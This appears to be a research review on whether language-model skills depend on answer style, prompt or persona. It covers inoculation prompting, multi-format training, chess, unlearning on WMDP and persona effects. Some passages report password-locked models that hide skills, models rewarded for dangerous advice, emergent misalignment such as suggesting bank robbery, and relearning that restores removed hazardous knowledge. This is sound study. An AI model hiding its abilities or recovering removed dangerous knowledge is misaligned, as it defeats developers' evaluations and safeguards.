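Ryd takes the chess results as a sign that harder skills may be more entangled with style, but warns that chess differs from the other tasks in several ways. For instance, its answers are longer, which could produce a larger gap even if a change of style did the same damage to each part. Suppose the change lowers the chance of getting each part right from 99% to 95%. An answer with one part then has a gap of 0.04. An answer with six parts, all of which must be right, has a gap of 0.22, because the chance of getting all six right falls by 22%, from 94.1% (0.99⁶) to 73.5% (0.95⁶).

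The model often kept the style it had learned for a task whatever the prompt requested, and in some cases adherence to the requested style fell to 0%. The training data made this easy. If every table puzzle has a bold answer and every question about 2024 has a plain one, the model can learn to choose the style from the task alone and ignore the instruction. Ryd tried to prevent this by first teaching the model to connect each style with a named character, but it didn't help.

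The same effect could make inoculation prompting fail. A model might learn to cheat on programming tasks regardless of the prompt but behave well on everything else. A developer who tested it only in conversation would wrongly conclude that the method had worked.

Ryd thinks the simplicity of the tasks is probably the biggest reason to doubt that the results apply to real mathematics and programming. The other main limitation is that the experiment used supervised fine-tuning, whereas developers now teach many advanced skills through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may link skill and style differently, because the model practises in its own style instead of copying someone else's.

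### A version with reinforcement learning

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) ran something close to an RL version of Ryd's experiment. They trained a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model to answer directly, without written reasoning. Each prompt combined a request for advice with exact instructions, such as avoiding exclamation marks or ending every sentence with a particular word. They rewarded the model for giving dangerous advice, which represented a bad habit, and for following the instructions, which represented a useful skill.

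They compared ordinary inoculation prompting with a variant that starts earlier. In this variant, they first trained the model on documents about an invented token that marks a special setting where AI systems may misbehave, then placed that token in the prompts during RL. For both methods, they tested the finished model with the training prompt and with a neutral one.

Instruction-following improved steadily and was about equally good under both prompts. This is encouraging for inoculation prompting, because the model kept the skill even without the prompt used in training. But following punctuation rules is closer to Ryd's easy tasks than to chess, and the model already had some training as an assistant. The experiment also changed the prompt and the harmfulness of the advice, whereas Ryd changed the form of the answer.

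The bad habit wasn't entirely limited to the prompt either. O'Brien and colleagues tested the models under the neutral prompt, with and without exact instructions added to the questions. Models trained with the invented token gave dangerous advice more often when the questions included the instructions, because the instructions had become a cue for the habit. Models trained with ordinary inoculation prompting hardly changed. An evaluator who asked only plain questions would have underestimated how often the first group misbehaved.

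### When the wanted behaviour stays behind

Other experiments have found that inoculation can suppress the behaviour a developer wants to keep. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* repeated seven earlier set-ups, mostly with small models and only one training run per result. In one, Qwen2.5 models learned from French answers written in capitals, with an instruction asking for capitals. When the instruction was the same in every example, the models later used almost no French without it. When the instruction was worded in many different ways, the models did use French without it, but still not capitals.

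The post calls this conditionalization, meaning that the model shows a behaviour much more strongly when some pattern from its training is present. The pattern doesn't need to be related to the behaviour. In some set-ups, putting an unrelated sentence, such as a fact about bismuth, before each training example also suppressed what the model had learned. But in an experiment with Spanish and capitals, unrelated sentences suppressed neither.

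In three experiments on harmful or dishonest training data, varying the wording restored the wanted behaviour but also undid much of the protection against wider misbehaviour. A developer may therefore have to choose between keeping a useful behaviour and suppressing a harmful one.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) took a different approach by making the training prompt more specific. It trained models on data that could pass on both useful capabilities and a preference for a certain animal. The prompts ranged from the meaningless "Lorem ipsum" to ones that named the preference precisely. The precise prompts gave some of the best results for keeping the capabilities while avoiding the preference.

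In August 2026, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues tested a likely cause of conditionalization in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. If every training example has the same inoculation prompt, nothing in the data indicates that the wanted behaviour should also appear without it. In their training sets, 5% of the examples showed only the wanted behaviour, and they gave those examples a neutral prompt instead. Across five set-ups, this substantially increased the wanted behaviour in ordinary use, even though the model trained on the same answers. Using several kinds of prompt for those examples also made the unwanted behaviour less likely to appear when nobody had asked for it.

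Most of these experiments test habits rather than skills. For example, a Qwen2.5 model that stops using French by default can presumably still write it when asked. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* came closest to testing a skill when it tried to repeat Wichers and colleagues' programming experiment, but the results of that attempt were inconclusive.

Skills may be harder to tie to a prompt than habits. An instruction can make a model more likely to answer in Spanish, but it can't make the model do something it doesn't know how to do. If Tan and colleagues' explanation is right, the model should then learn the skill in a general way, because the instruction hasn't made the skill more probable.

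In an experiment by Riché and colleagues, a new skill also carried over from one prompt to another. They trained a model to answer in French written in a cipher that shifts each letter by an amount set by its position in the word. Before training, no prompt could make the model use this cipher. They used inoculation prompting to try to keep this unwanted skill from appearing under an ordinary prompt, but the model still used the cipher. The skill was weak, however. Even after 50,000 examples of ordinary fine-tuning, the quality of the decoded French was only a little above 0.20.

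### Training in several formats at once

If a model can't use a skill in another answer style because it never practised it there, training on a mix of styles should help. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, tested this with output formats. They took 11,842 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks and had language models rewrite each as a true/false question, a fill-in-the-blank sentence and an open question. Each format had three wordings, and the model being tested had to get at least two right to pass.

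They kept all versions of each question in the same set, either training or test, so training couldn't simply give a model the answers to the test questions. Any improvement had to come mainly from better use of what the model already knew.

The table gives the share of test questions that GLM4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter open-weight model, passed after different kinds of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning runs in the two middle rows used the same number of training examples. For the third row, a random 30% of the training questions were rewritten in all four formats, and the rest stayed as multiple choice.

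| Fine-tuning | Multiple choice (%) | True/false (%) | Fill in the blank (%) | Open (%) | At least one format (%) | All four formats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 62.6 | 24.8 | 26.6 | 76.7 | 12.1 |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2 | 63.5 | 22.6 | 26.6 | 81.6 | 12.1 |
| 30% of questions in four formats | 51.6 | 73.9 | 28.0 | 30.7 | 90.4 | 17.0 |
| All questions in four formats | 52.7 | 77.5 | 32.5 | 34.2 | 92.2 | 19.6 |

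Training GLM4-9B on multiple-choice questions raised its multiple-choice score by 5.5 points but did not improve its score on open questions. On Ryd's easy tasks, by contrast, the gains carried over to another answer style. The two results are compatible if the models learned different things. Ryd's model learned new facts and a new rule, which it could then state in bold or in plain text. GLM4-9B mostly learned how to handle multiple-choice questions, which helps little when there are no options.

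Mixed training raised the open-question score by 4.1 points with the same number of examples, so the amount of training can't explain the improvement. When Liu and colleagues rewrote only 10% of the questions, the share passed in all four formats rose to 16.2%, which was more than half of the improvement from rewriting all of them. A small Llama model showed the same general pattern. On a separate collection of reasoning tasks, the gains were much smaller, and the open-question score rose only from 23.4% to 24.6%.

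Liu and colleagues measure robustness by dividing the share of questions passed in all four formats by the share passed in at least one. For the untrained model this is 12.1/76.7, or about 16%. This ratio understates how consistently the model can use its knowledge across formats, because the "at least one format" share includes many lucky guesses. Someone tossing a coin would get at least two of three true/false wordings right half the time.

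The share of items passed in all four formats is a better guide, because a model can't easily pass open questions by guessing. A smaller problem is that this measure can understate a model's ability, since a faulty version in any format can make the model fail the whole item. Human annotators judged that about 8% of the rewritten questions they checked didn't preserve the original answer.

Larger models need this training less. The 32-billion-parameter version of GLM4 passed 26.0% of the questions in all four formats without any fine-tuning, more than the smaller model did after full training. Mixed training raised the larger model's score to 31.1%.

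### Why a skill might stick to a style

The best-supported explanation for the chess gap is that the model lacked practice in the other style. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues changed only which prompts accompanied the safe examples, the wanted behaviour became more general. Liu and colleagues got a similar benefit from mixing formats. But Ryd's easy tasks also came in only one style each, and those skills carried over almost completely between the cosmetic styles, so something else about chess must have contributed to the gap, such as its difficulty, the length of its answers or how quickly the model learned it.

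The swapped style might also take up capacity that the model needs for the problem, as Fan proposed for long JSON forms. A model that can barely solve a chess puzzle may do worse if it also has to hedge. This explanation is less convincing for bold and plain text, which differ by only a few asterisks, yet Ryd found a substantial gap there too.

Another possibility is that changing the answer style moves the model away from the internal state in which it learned the skill. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the internal activity of Qwen2.5 models under different prompts. The closer a prompt brought a model to its state during inoculated training, the more strongly the suppressed behaviour returned. Similarity in internal state predicted this return better than similarity in wording or meaning did.

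O'Brien and colleagues saw a related effect in models fine-tuned on risky advice together with the invented token. The models gave such advice 21% of the time without the token, and 51% of the time when the prompt merely described the model as being "in quarantine mode". So the link between a behaviour and its training prompt seems to be a matter of degree, which would fit the partial losses on chess. But the evidence on internal states is a correlation from two behaviours, and neither experiment measured whether a skill weakens in the same way.

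Repeating the chess experiment with a small share of the puzzles in the other style would help separate these explanations. If the gap closed, the model had probably lacked practice. If it stayed, the style itself was probably making chess harder.

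## When training makes an ability disappear, is it gone or hidden?

Ryd's models had trouble using new skills in styles they hadn't practised. A model can also stop showing a skill it already had when developers train it on something else. The training may have destroyed the skill by overwriting the parameters behind it, or it may only have hidden the skill by changing how the model answers.

Researchers usually test whether a skill is gone or hidden by trying to bring it back. If a small intervention restores the score and couldn't have taught the skill, the skill must have survived. A student who fails an algebra exam with a fever and passes it two days later knew algebra all along. If the student had taken a term of lessons between the two exams, they might have learned it then.

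Skills that researchers have hidden on purpose tend to come back quickly. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes models trained to show certain skills only when the prompt contained a password. A few good demonstrations often brought those skills back without the password. A failed attempt to recover a skill is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the recovery method may be poor.

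### Imitating another model

In a study published in May 2026, researchers used LoRA to train student models to imitate teacher models' answers to Alpaca, a collection of general chat requests. The models came from several families, including Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek, Claude and GPT. The researchers then gave the students 200 problems from each of four tests: IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions; MMLU; MATH-500, which contains competition mathematics; and a set of olympiad problems.

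Scores on IFEval and MMLU mostly stayed about the same. Some students did much worse than before on MATH-500 and the olympiad problems, though how much worse depended heavily on the pair of models. Within MATH-500, scores fell more on harder problems. An MMLU answer is a single token, while olympiad problems need a long chain of reasoning, so the training seemed to harm extended reasoning much more than knowledge. With 200 problems, the margin of error on a score near 50% is about seven points, so the small drops may be noise.

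Almost none of the training data involved mathematics. Alpaca contains some simple maths problems, but the losses were the same when the researchers removed these problems.

The same effect may have lowered accuracy in Ryd's experiments, where Claude Sonnet wrote many of the training examples. But it wouldn't easily explain the gap between hedging and confident answers, because Sonnet wrote both kinds.

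### Four explanations for the loss

Qwen students lost accuracy even when they imitated Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which are both stronger than they are, so the losses can't all come from students learning weak maths from weak teachers. Weaker teachers did tend to cause larger losses, but a line fitted across all the student-teacher pairs predicted a substantial loss even when the two were equally good. The trend also depended on the Llama models, which are poor at maths and tended to harm the students they taught. Without them, the correlation fell to 0.389.

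Another possibility is that the teacher's text was so unlike the student's own that learning it disturbed the parameters. The usual measure of how unexpected a text is for a model is its perplexity:

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal per token, in bits)

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8. The perplexity of the teacher's answers only weakly predicted how much ability a student lost. Lists of three-digit numbers generated by the teacher had a higher perplexity than its chat answers, but training students on them did much less harm.

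The third explanation is that the training added something like random noise to the parameters, which would make the model worse at everything. To test this, the researchers trained students on examples where half the prompts had a "mode A" label and were paired with the student's own answers, and half had a "mode B" label and were paired with the teacher's. The trained student solved maths problems as well as before in mode A and did worse only in mode B. Because the same parameters produced both results, general damage can't explain the loss.

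This experiment shows that a student model can learn its teacher's style and keep its own ability to do mathematics. It doesn't prove that the ability always survives, because half of the training data came from the student itself and may have protected it.

The researchers favour the fourth explanation, that the student adopts a reasoning style it isn't good at. A reasoning style is the phrases, steps, checks and notation a model habitually uses to solve a problem. For example, Qwen models normally use LaTeX and Markdown in their solutions, but they stopped after imitating Llama 3.1 8B, which rarely uses them when answering chat requests. Reinforcement learning had taught the Qwen models to solve problems in their own style, so they may never have learned to solve them in Llama's.

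### Evidence that the mathematics survived

The best evidence that the ability was hidden comes from giving the students a little more training on their own chat answers, written before they trained with the teacher. This usually restored their scores quickly. The answers were to general chat requests, so they couldn't have taught the students to solve olympiad problems.

Accuracy also recovered when the researchers began each solution with some text from the original model and let the student continue. This is harder to interpret because the opening of a good solution gives away part of the work, so the researchers gave the same Qwen openings to Llama models. The Qwen students that had imitated Llama improved much faster than the Llama models, so the openings probably triggered the students' original way of working as well as helping with the problem.

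Two Qwen3 models can reason in a separate passage before they reply. When the researchers trained them on the teacher's answers with this reasoning switched off, then switched it on for the test, the models lost less of their mathematical ability. The training had changed how they wrote their replies, but had not taught them to imitate the teacher in the reasoning passage, where they did the mathematics.

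In another test, students imitated their own answers, written in the voice of a pirate. Their maths scores hardly changed, and the only scores that fell were on IFEval, which penalizes some pirate mannerisms. A new tone by itself therefore did little harm, which fits the weak effect of tone on Ryd's easier tasks.

Inoculation prompting, used here to keep the student from adopting the teacher's style, had mixed results. Prompts with examples of the teacher's answers reduced the loss of ability for DeepSeek and the largest Qwen model, but were less effective for Llama 3.3 70B and the smallest Qwen. Prompts with a Qwen model's answers instead of the teacher's never helped.

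These results are good evidence that much of the lost skill was still there, but weaker evidence that style caused the loss. A student that imitates brief chat answers might learn to write out fewer steps, leaving it less room to reason. Its own earlier answers would then restore the score by making its solutions longer again. Comparing solution lengths before and after each stage of training would help separate these two explanations.

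### Evidence that some of it was gone

If training only makes a model use its skill less often, the model should still succeed sometimes when it gets many attempts. The chance of at least one correct answer in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

where p is the chance of success on each attempt. The table shows why this test needs care.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
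|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 83% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 1% | 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem, before and after training it to imitate Llama 3.1 8B. The gap between the two versions narrowed with more attempts but didn't close. The narrowing is only modest evidence that the skill was hidden, since the formula predicts it whenever the weaker version has some chance of success. The remaining gap might mean that after training, the model could no longer solve some problems at all, or that it solved them about 1% of the time.

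Reinforcement learning on olympiad problems should also bring a hidden skill back, because it rewards every correct solution the model finds. It worked for some students but not others. The researchers suspect better settings would have recovered more, so these failures don't show the skill was gone.

LoRA adds only a small correction to the original parameters, so it could also have made the loss look more superficial than ordinary training would. The researchers therefore repeated the main experiments on the models below 100 billion parameters, this time training every parameter. The Qwen models again recovered completely with a little of their own data. Llama 3.3 70B recovered only partly, and it did worse under both mode labels instead of just the teacher's.

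The researchers suggest that the larger Llama model couldn't easily tell the smaller model's text from its own, so it had no clear signal for when to use each style. They admit that this doesn't explain why the problem appeared only when they trained all the parameters. The Qwen models' mathematical ability was therefore almost certainly hidden, but Llama 3.3 70B may have lost some of its ability.

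### The chess puzzle

A similar question about training a model for conversation had come up in chess a few years earlier. In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, which continues whatever text it receives. That week, Carlini (2023) observed in *Playing chess with large language models* that machine-learning systems had previously been good at chess only if their designers built them to play games. The new model could play from just a written list of moves.

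The chat models of the time had a much worse reputation for chess. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, an early forum post, mentions the many funny videos of ChatGPT confidently making illegal moves, but argues that it could play at a rating of around 1000 when prompted correctly. A later note adds that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct plays at around 1800 to 2000.

These are Elo ratings, which predict a player's average result from the difference d between two ratings:

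expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a difference of 800 points, the stronger player should score about 99%.

In November 2024, a blogger known as dynomight had 13 language models play Stockfish, a chess program, at its lowest difficulty. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reported that they all played poorly except gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which played surprisingly well. The blogger offered four possible reasons: training a model to follow instructions or chat destroys a skill that large models have at first, OpenAI had trained this model on more chess, some network designs suit chess better, or different kinds of training data compete with each other. One reader thought OpenAI was cheating by secretly passing the moves to a chess program.

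The problem with the first of these reasons is that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had been trained to follow instructions too, so this training can't always ruin a model's chess. The experiment also had technical problems. For example, some models played far worse if the list of moves in the prompt ended with a space.

About a week later, a second post gave a better explanation. According to Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, dynomight now attributed the difference mainly to the chat format, and had found prompts that made GPT-4o, a chat model, play almost as well as the completion model. The two changes that helped most were including three examples of a move list with a valid next move, and having the model repeat all the moves so far before giving its own.

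Three examples are too few to teach chess, so GPT-4o must have had most of the skill already. The format may have mattered because of the training data. Willison points to a 2023 OpenAI paper, which mentions that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games written as lists of moves, all by players rated 1800 or higher. A conversation about chess looks very different from such a list, but repeating the moves puts a familiar list directly before the answer.

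Repeating them may also help the model work out where the pieces are, which is Willison's explanation. Models find this difficult. When *ChessArena* (2025) had models play "blindfold", with only the history of moves, they reconstructed the board very poorly. However, a model can sometimes choose a good move without an accurate board, because many openings and common positions recur in the training data.

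### When fine-tuning didn't restore the chess

*When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024) describes an attempt to bring out a skill by fine-tuning on a format that may hide it. The attempt only partly worked. The experiment presented the same games to gpt-3.5-turbo, a chat model, in two formats. One put all the moves so far in a single block in the prompt, and the other alternated the moves between the user's messages and the model's.

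Before fine-tuning, even the better prompts produced an illegal move about 5% of the time, and others more than 25%. The completion model made an illegal move 0.1% of the time as White and 0.25% as Black. If errors are independent, a player with a 5% error rate has a 13% chance of making 40 legal moves in a row, compared with 96% for a player with a 0.1% error rate.

With the best prompts, the chat model's legal moves were about as good as the completion model's. There was no clear difference in regret, which is how much worse a move is than the best one available, as measured by Stockfish. The chat model seems to have been able to choose strong moves but less reliable at following the rules.

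Fine-tuning removed most of the differences among the single-block prompts. Performance on the alternating prompts also improved but remained clearly worse, and models fine-tuned on them often chose different moves from the others. An evaluator who had fine-tuned only on alternating messages would therefore have underestimated the model's ability, even after what looked like a serious effort to elicit it.

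Readers objected that the fine-tuning may have been too light. OpenAI's service probably adjusted only a small part of the model, and more examples might have closed the gap. The post originally had a title about fine-tuning in general, but now makes a claim only about GPT-3.5 and chess. The narrower claim seems right, since the result shows that one round of fine-tuning can miss a skill, but not how often this happens.

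Later work also makes it unlikely that chat training generally destroys a model's ability to play chess. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), the instruction-trained version of a small Qwen2.5 model followed the required format better and scored better on chess than the version without that training.

GPT-4o played much worse in a different test. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested models against an opponent that chose its moves at random. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o drew 90% of its games and won about 3%. This result alone would suggest that GPT-4o couldn't play chess, but with the improved prompts it had played almost as well as the completion model. The two tests may not have used the same version, and they differed in more than the prompt, but the model's knowledge of chess is unlikely to have changed that much between them.

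In the same test, Qwen2.5-72B lost 90% of its games because it failed to follow instructions and only 3% by checkmate, so we can learn almost nothing from its score about how well it plays chess. As of December 2025, only models that reason before they reply had done better than 50% against the random player, though newer models may do better.

A prompt can restore a model's test score without restoring the whole skill. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested whether prompts that improve a model's score on chess puzzles also improve its play against Stockfish, in stretches of at most ten moves by the model. Better puzzle solving was not enough to show better play, and one Qwen model rarely made illegal moves but was still often checkmated. A prompt that removes illegal moves has therefore restored part of the skill, and an evaluator would need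 games against an opponent to test the rest.

### Knowledge that developers want to remove

The loss of skill was unintended in the first two cases, but in unlearning, developers deliberately train a model to remove particular knowledge. Unlearning fails if the knowledge is only hidden. If the model's parameters are public, anyone can retrain it and perhaps bring the knowledge back.

The standard test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are "proxies" because they cover facts that are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) stress in *Deep Ignorance* that WMDP-Bio, the biology part, measures factual knowledge and doesn't directly measure whether a model could help someone cause harm.

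Researchers call the material that a model should lose the forget set and the material it should keep the retain set. After unlearning, they often fine-tune the model briefly to see whether the lost knowledge returns, which they call relearning. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite a striking example by Łucki and colleagues. Unlearning lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After relearning on just five examples from the retain set, it scored 62.4%. The share of the loss that came back was

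(62.4 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9) = 94%

Five examples from outside the forget set can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so the unlearning appears to have only hidden the knowledge.

### One model, two verdicts

Feng and colleagues found that this conclusion depends on how the evaluator reads the answers. They applied relearning to models treated with one of two common unlearning methods. RMU disrupts the model's internal activity when the model processes text from the forget set, and NPO trains the model to make answers from the forget set less likely.

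Relearning tended to restore the original accuracy on WMDP-Bio when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. It did not when they compared the average probabilities of the full answer texts, particularly for the NPO models. An evaluator who used letters would therefore conclude that the knowledge was hidden, while one who used full texts could conclude that it was gone from the same model.

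Relearning also took effect sooner when its data had the same format as the unlearning data than when the same information came in a different format. Liu and colleagues had similarly found that training on multiple-choice questions improved a model's multiple-choice score but not its answers to open questions.

In another experiment, Feng and colleagues looked for the shortest added text that would make a model give the right answer, and counted a success if that text was short enough. They tested the original model and the two unlearned ones, and read the answers in three ways.

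| What counts as the right answer | After RMU | After NPO |
|---|---|---|
| The correct letter is the likeliest of the four | Slightly fewer successes | Slightly fewer successes |
| The correct letter is the likeliest of all possible tokens | Far fewer successes | Far fewer successes |
| The model writes out the correct answer | Fewer successes in biology and computer security | More successes |

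NPO seems to have made the model more likely to reveal what it was supposed to forget, judging by the last measure. Both methods look successful on the middle measure, but that one is the easiest to misread, because a model could pass it by learning not to answer with letters while its preference among the four letters stayed much the same.

Relearning improves letter scores but not text scores, and there are two possible explanations. The model may still have the knowledge and recognize the right answer, but be unable to put it into words. Or relearning may have taught it to do better on multiple-choice tests without any knowledge of the subject. The second explanation is worth taking seriously because it would mean that some apparent recoveries aren't real.

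### Recovering facts that a model never knew

Feng and colleagues tested the second explanation with ten multiple-choice questions about each of 200 invented authors. Their model, Phi-1.5, was released before these authors were invented, so its original training data could not have included facts about them. After fine-tuning on some of the questions, the model did significantly better on questions not used in fine-tuning.

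The authors were unrelated, so the training couldn't have taught the model the missing facts. The model must have learned some pattern in how the questions or the wrong answers were written. In an ordinary relearning test, the same improvement would look like the model recovering forgotten knowledge.

A specially optimized prompt can have a similar effect. Łucki and colleagues had searched automatically for a string of 100 tokens that, placed before each question, raised an unlearned model's score to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues point out that choosing among four answers takes 2 bits, so getting 55% of 1,300 questions right takes about

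1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits. The prompt could in principle contain the answers itself.

That is an upper limit and probably overstates the danger. Łucki and colleagues optimized the string on fewer than ten questions, so there is no obvious way it could contain the answers to the others. But the string doesn't need to contain answers if a simple rule of thumb works nearly as well. In another test, Feng and colleagues optimized a string on a small Llama model that they had trained on the test answers. The same string raised the score of the original model, which lacked that training, from 39.9% to 53.8%.

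The effect of such strings also depends on the answer format. With one string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when the researchers read its letter probabilities and 26.3% when they checked its written answers. A person seeking information from this model would have learned very little.

### Questions that a model can answer without knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option on WMDP-Bio gives 46% accuracy. The base model in Łucki and colleagues' example scored 64.4%, only 18 points more than this rule, which ignores the question. If relearning only taught a model to prefer long options, its score could rise from 30% to 46%, which could account for about half of the recovery to 62.4%.

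O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the test. For the first, they gave three other models the options without the questions and removed every item that all three could guess, which left 868 of the nearly 1,300 items. For the second, the cloze version, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, corrected for length, and never showed the options together. They left out items that make no sense without a list, such as those with "all of the above" as an option. This version has 1,076 items.

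The cloze version is harder, because the model can't compare the options, and like an open question it's closer to real use.

### Comparison with models that never learned

The main problem with relearning as a test is that we rarely know how much the same training would teach a model that never had the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues provide this comparison. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without documents related to the topic. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models kept their general knowledge but had little chance to learn the material in WMDP-Bio.

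For comparison, the researchers took the model trained on ordinary data and applied circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on a chosen subject. Circuit breaking looked slightly better than filtering on the stricter multiple-choice test, but filtering looked slightly better on the cloze test, where the filtered model scored no higher than chance. From these scores alone, an evaluator couldn't have told which model had lost access to its knowledge and which had never learned it.

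Fine-tuning both kinds of model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the subject quickly removed the protection from circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores. Since the articles taught the filtered models nothing about the subject, they probably taught the circuit-broken models nothing about it either, so the knowledge that reappeared must have been there before.

It was also much harder to teach the subject to the filtered models, which showed substantial resistance to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The comparison with five examples is rough because the models and methods differ, but it gives some idea of how much more material it takes to teach this knowledge than to uncover it.

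A higher score does not necessarily mean that a model has gained knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on documents that were deliberately wrong about the subject, hoping to make the knowledge even harder to acquire, but the models' scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit weaknesses in the questions.

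O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on summaries of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the relevant summary was in the prompt. A developer could correctly report that such a model had never learned the material, even though the model could still use it when someone supplied the documents. The researchers note that a person who can find the right documents could also read them without the model, so the model may add little.

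## Does the character a model plays change what it can do?

In the imitation study, some models lost much of their mathematical ability when they imitated another model's writing style. A persona can change even more than a writing style can, because it may set a model's tone, opinions and apparent knowledge at once. Developers train most chat models to play a helpful assistant, and users often add a second character in the prompt, such as an experienced tax lawyer.

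### How a character could have its own level of skill

In pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of writers. This text can include records of chess games by both beginners and strong players. A model that predicts both well has to continue a beginner's game with weaker moves, even if it would predict better ones for a stronger player.

Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah developed this view in *The Persona Selection Model* (February 2026). They compare a pretrained model to an author who can write many characters. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, called the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, so characters who would give the answer in that example become more probable. In one experiment they cite, a model trained to use archaic bird names began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century,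 for example answering that the United States had 38 states.

If each character has its own level of skill, a model's accuracy is an average over the characters it might play:

P(correct | prompt) = Σ P(c | prompt) · P(correct | c)

Here c is a character, and the sum is over all characters. Marks and colleagues don't write this formula, but it follows from their account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a competent character gets 80% of questions right, a confused one gets 30%, and an ordinary prompt makes the competent one 95% likely. The model then scores 77.5%. A prompt that made the competent character certain would add 2.5 percentage points, while one that made the confused character certain would subtract 47.5. A persona could therefore lower a model's score much more than raise it.

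A character cannot know more than its author. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which someone says that water boils at 50°C. Another character could give the right temperature if the author wrote the mistake on purpose, but not if the author believes it too. The researchers suspect that many strange errors by AI assistants, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, come from limits of the underlying model.

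Some evidence for the account comes from inside a model. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained to give wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow task leads to bad behaviour more broadly.

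OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity that grew stronger after such training. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening the pattern made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour of the retrained versions. The training seems to have strengthened a character that the model could already play. This is good evidence that characters affect what a model tends to do, but the experiments didn't test whether they affect its skill.

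### Abilities that no writer had

Critics of the persona account doubt that characters can explain a model's abilities. They argue that a character learned from human writing should be about as capable as the people who did the writing. Current assistants already have abilities that no writer in the pretraining data had, so those abilities must come from somewhere else. On this view, characters will matter less as developers train models more heavily on difficult tasks. Critics also point out that the exact wording of a prompt affects answer quality much less than it used to.

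Marks and colleagues accept the premise. In *The persona selection model*, a forum copy of their post, they give the example of the syntax that Anthropic's models use to call tools, which no one in the pretraining data knew. They reply that the model learns that the Assistant knows this syntax, and continues to play the Assistant. The account may then still work as a description of behaviour, but they have conceded that some skill comes from later training, whichever character the model is playing when it uses that skill.

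It is unclear how much skill comes from training after pretraining. Marks and colleagues cite work by Guo and colleagues, who found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data. They also cite Donoway and colleagues, whose small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. Outside language, game-playing networks have become superhuman at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, without training on human games.

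Another objection is that the account explains results too easily. A commenter on *The persona selection model* discussed a case of emergent misalignment in which training a model to write insecure code made it express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain this by saying that people who write such code are more likely to be malicious. The commenter replied that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the account could have explained the opposite result just as well.

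Suppose one programmer in 1,000 is malicious, and that 90% of malicious programs and 10% of all others have a security flaw. A flawed program then has less than a 1% chance of coming from a malicious programmer. The reply was that the training examples add flaws for no apparent reason, which careless people rarely do. The commenter disputed this but admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away, and asked for predictions made in advance. Such predictions would also help with skill, because the account doesn't yet predict how many points a given character should gain or lose on a test.

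### Telling a model to be an expert

A simple test of the account is to assign the model a character in the prompt and see whether its score changes. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested four families of models on 2,410 factual questions, putting the persona in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The models did no better with a persona than without one. We would expect this if the ordinary assistant is already close to the most competent character available, but also if skill doesn't depend on character at all.

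Later results are more mixed. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports that expert personas often helped or made no difference, and occasionally hurt performance. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) suggests the effect depends on the task. On MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, a long expert persona improved answers in five of eight categories, including writing and reasoning. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, every version of the expert persona lowered accuracy, with the shortest lowering it the least.

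One proposed explanation for the MMLU loss is that the persona makes the model focus on following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. This resembles Fan's idea that a long form uses up capacity, and it is equally hard to confirm from scores alone. The MT-Bench gains also call for some caution, because an answer that sounds like an expert's may score higher for quality without being more accurate.

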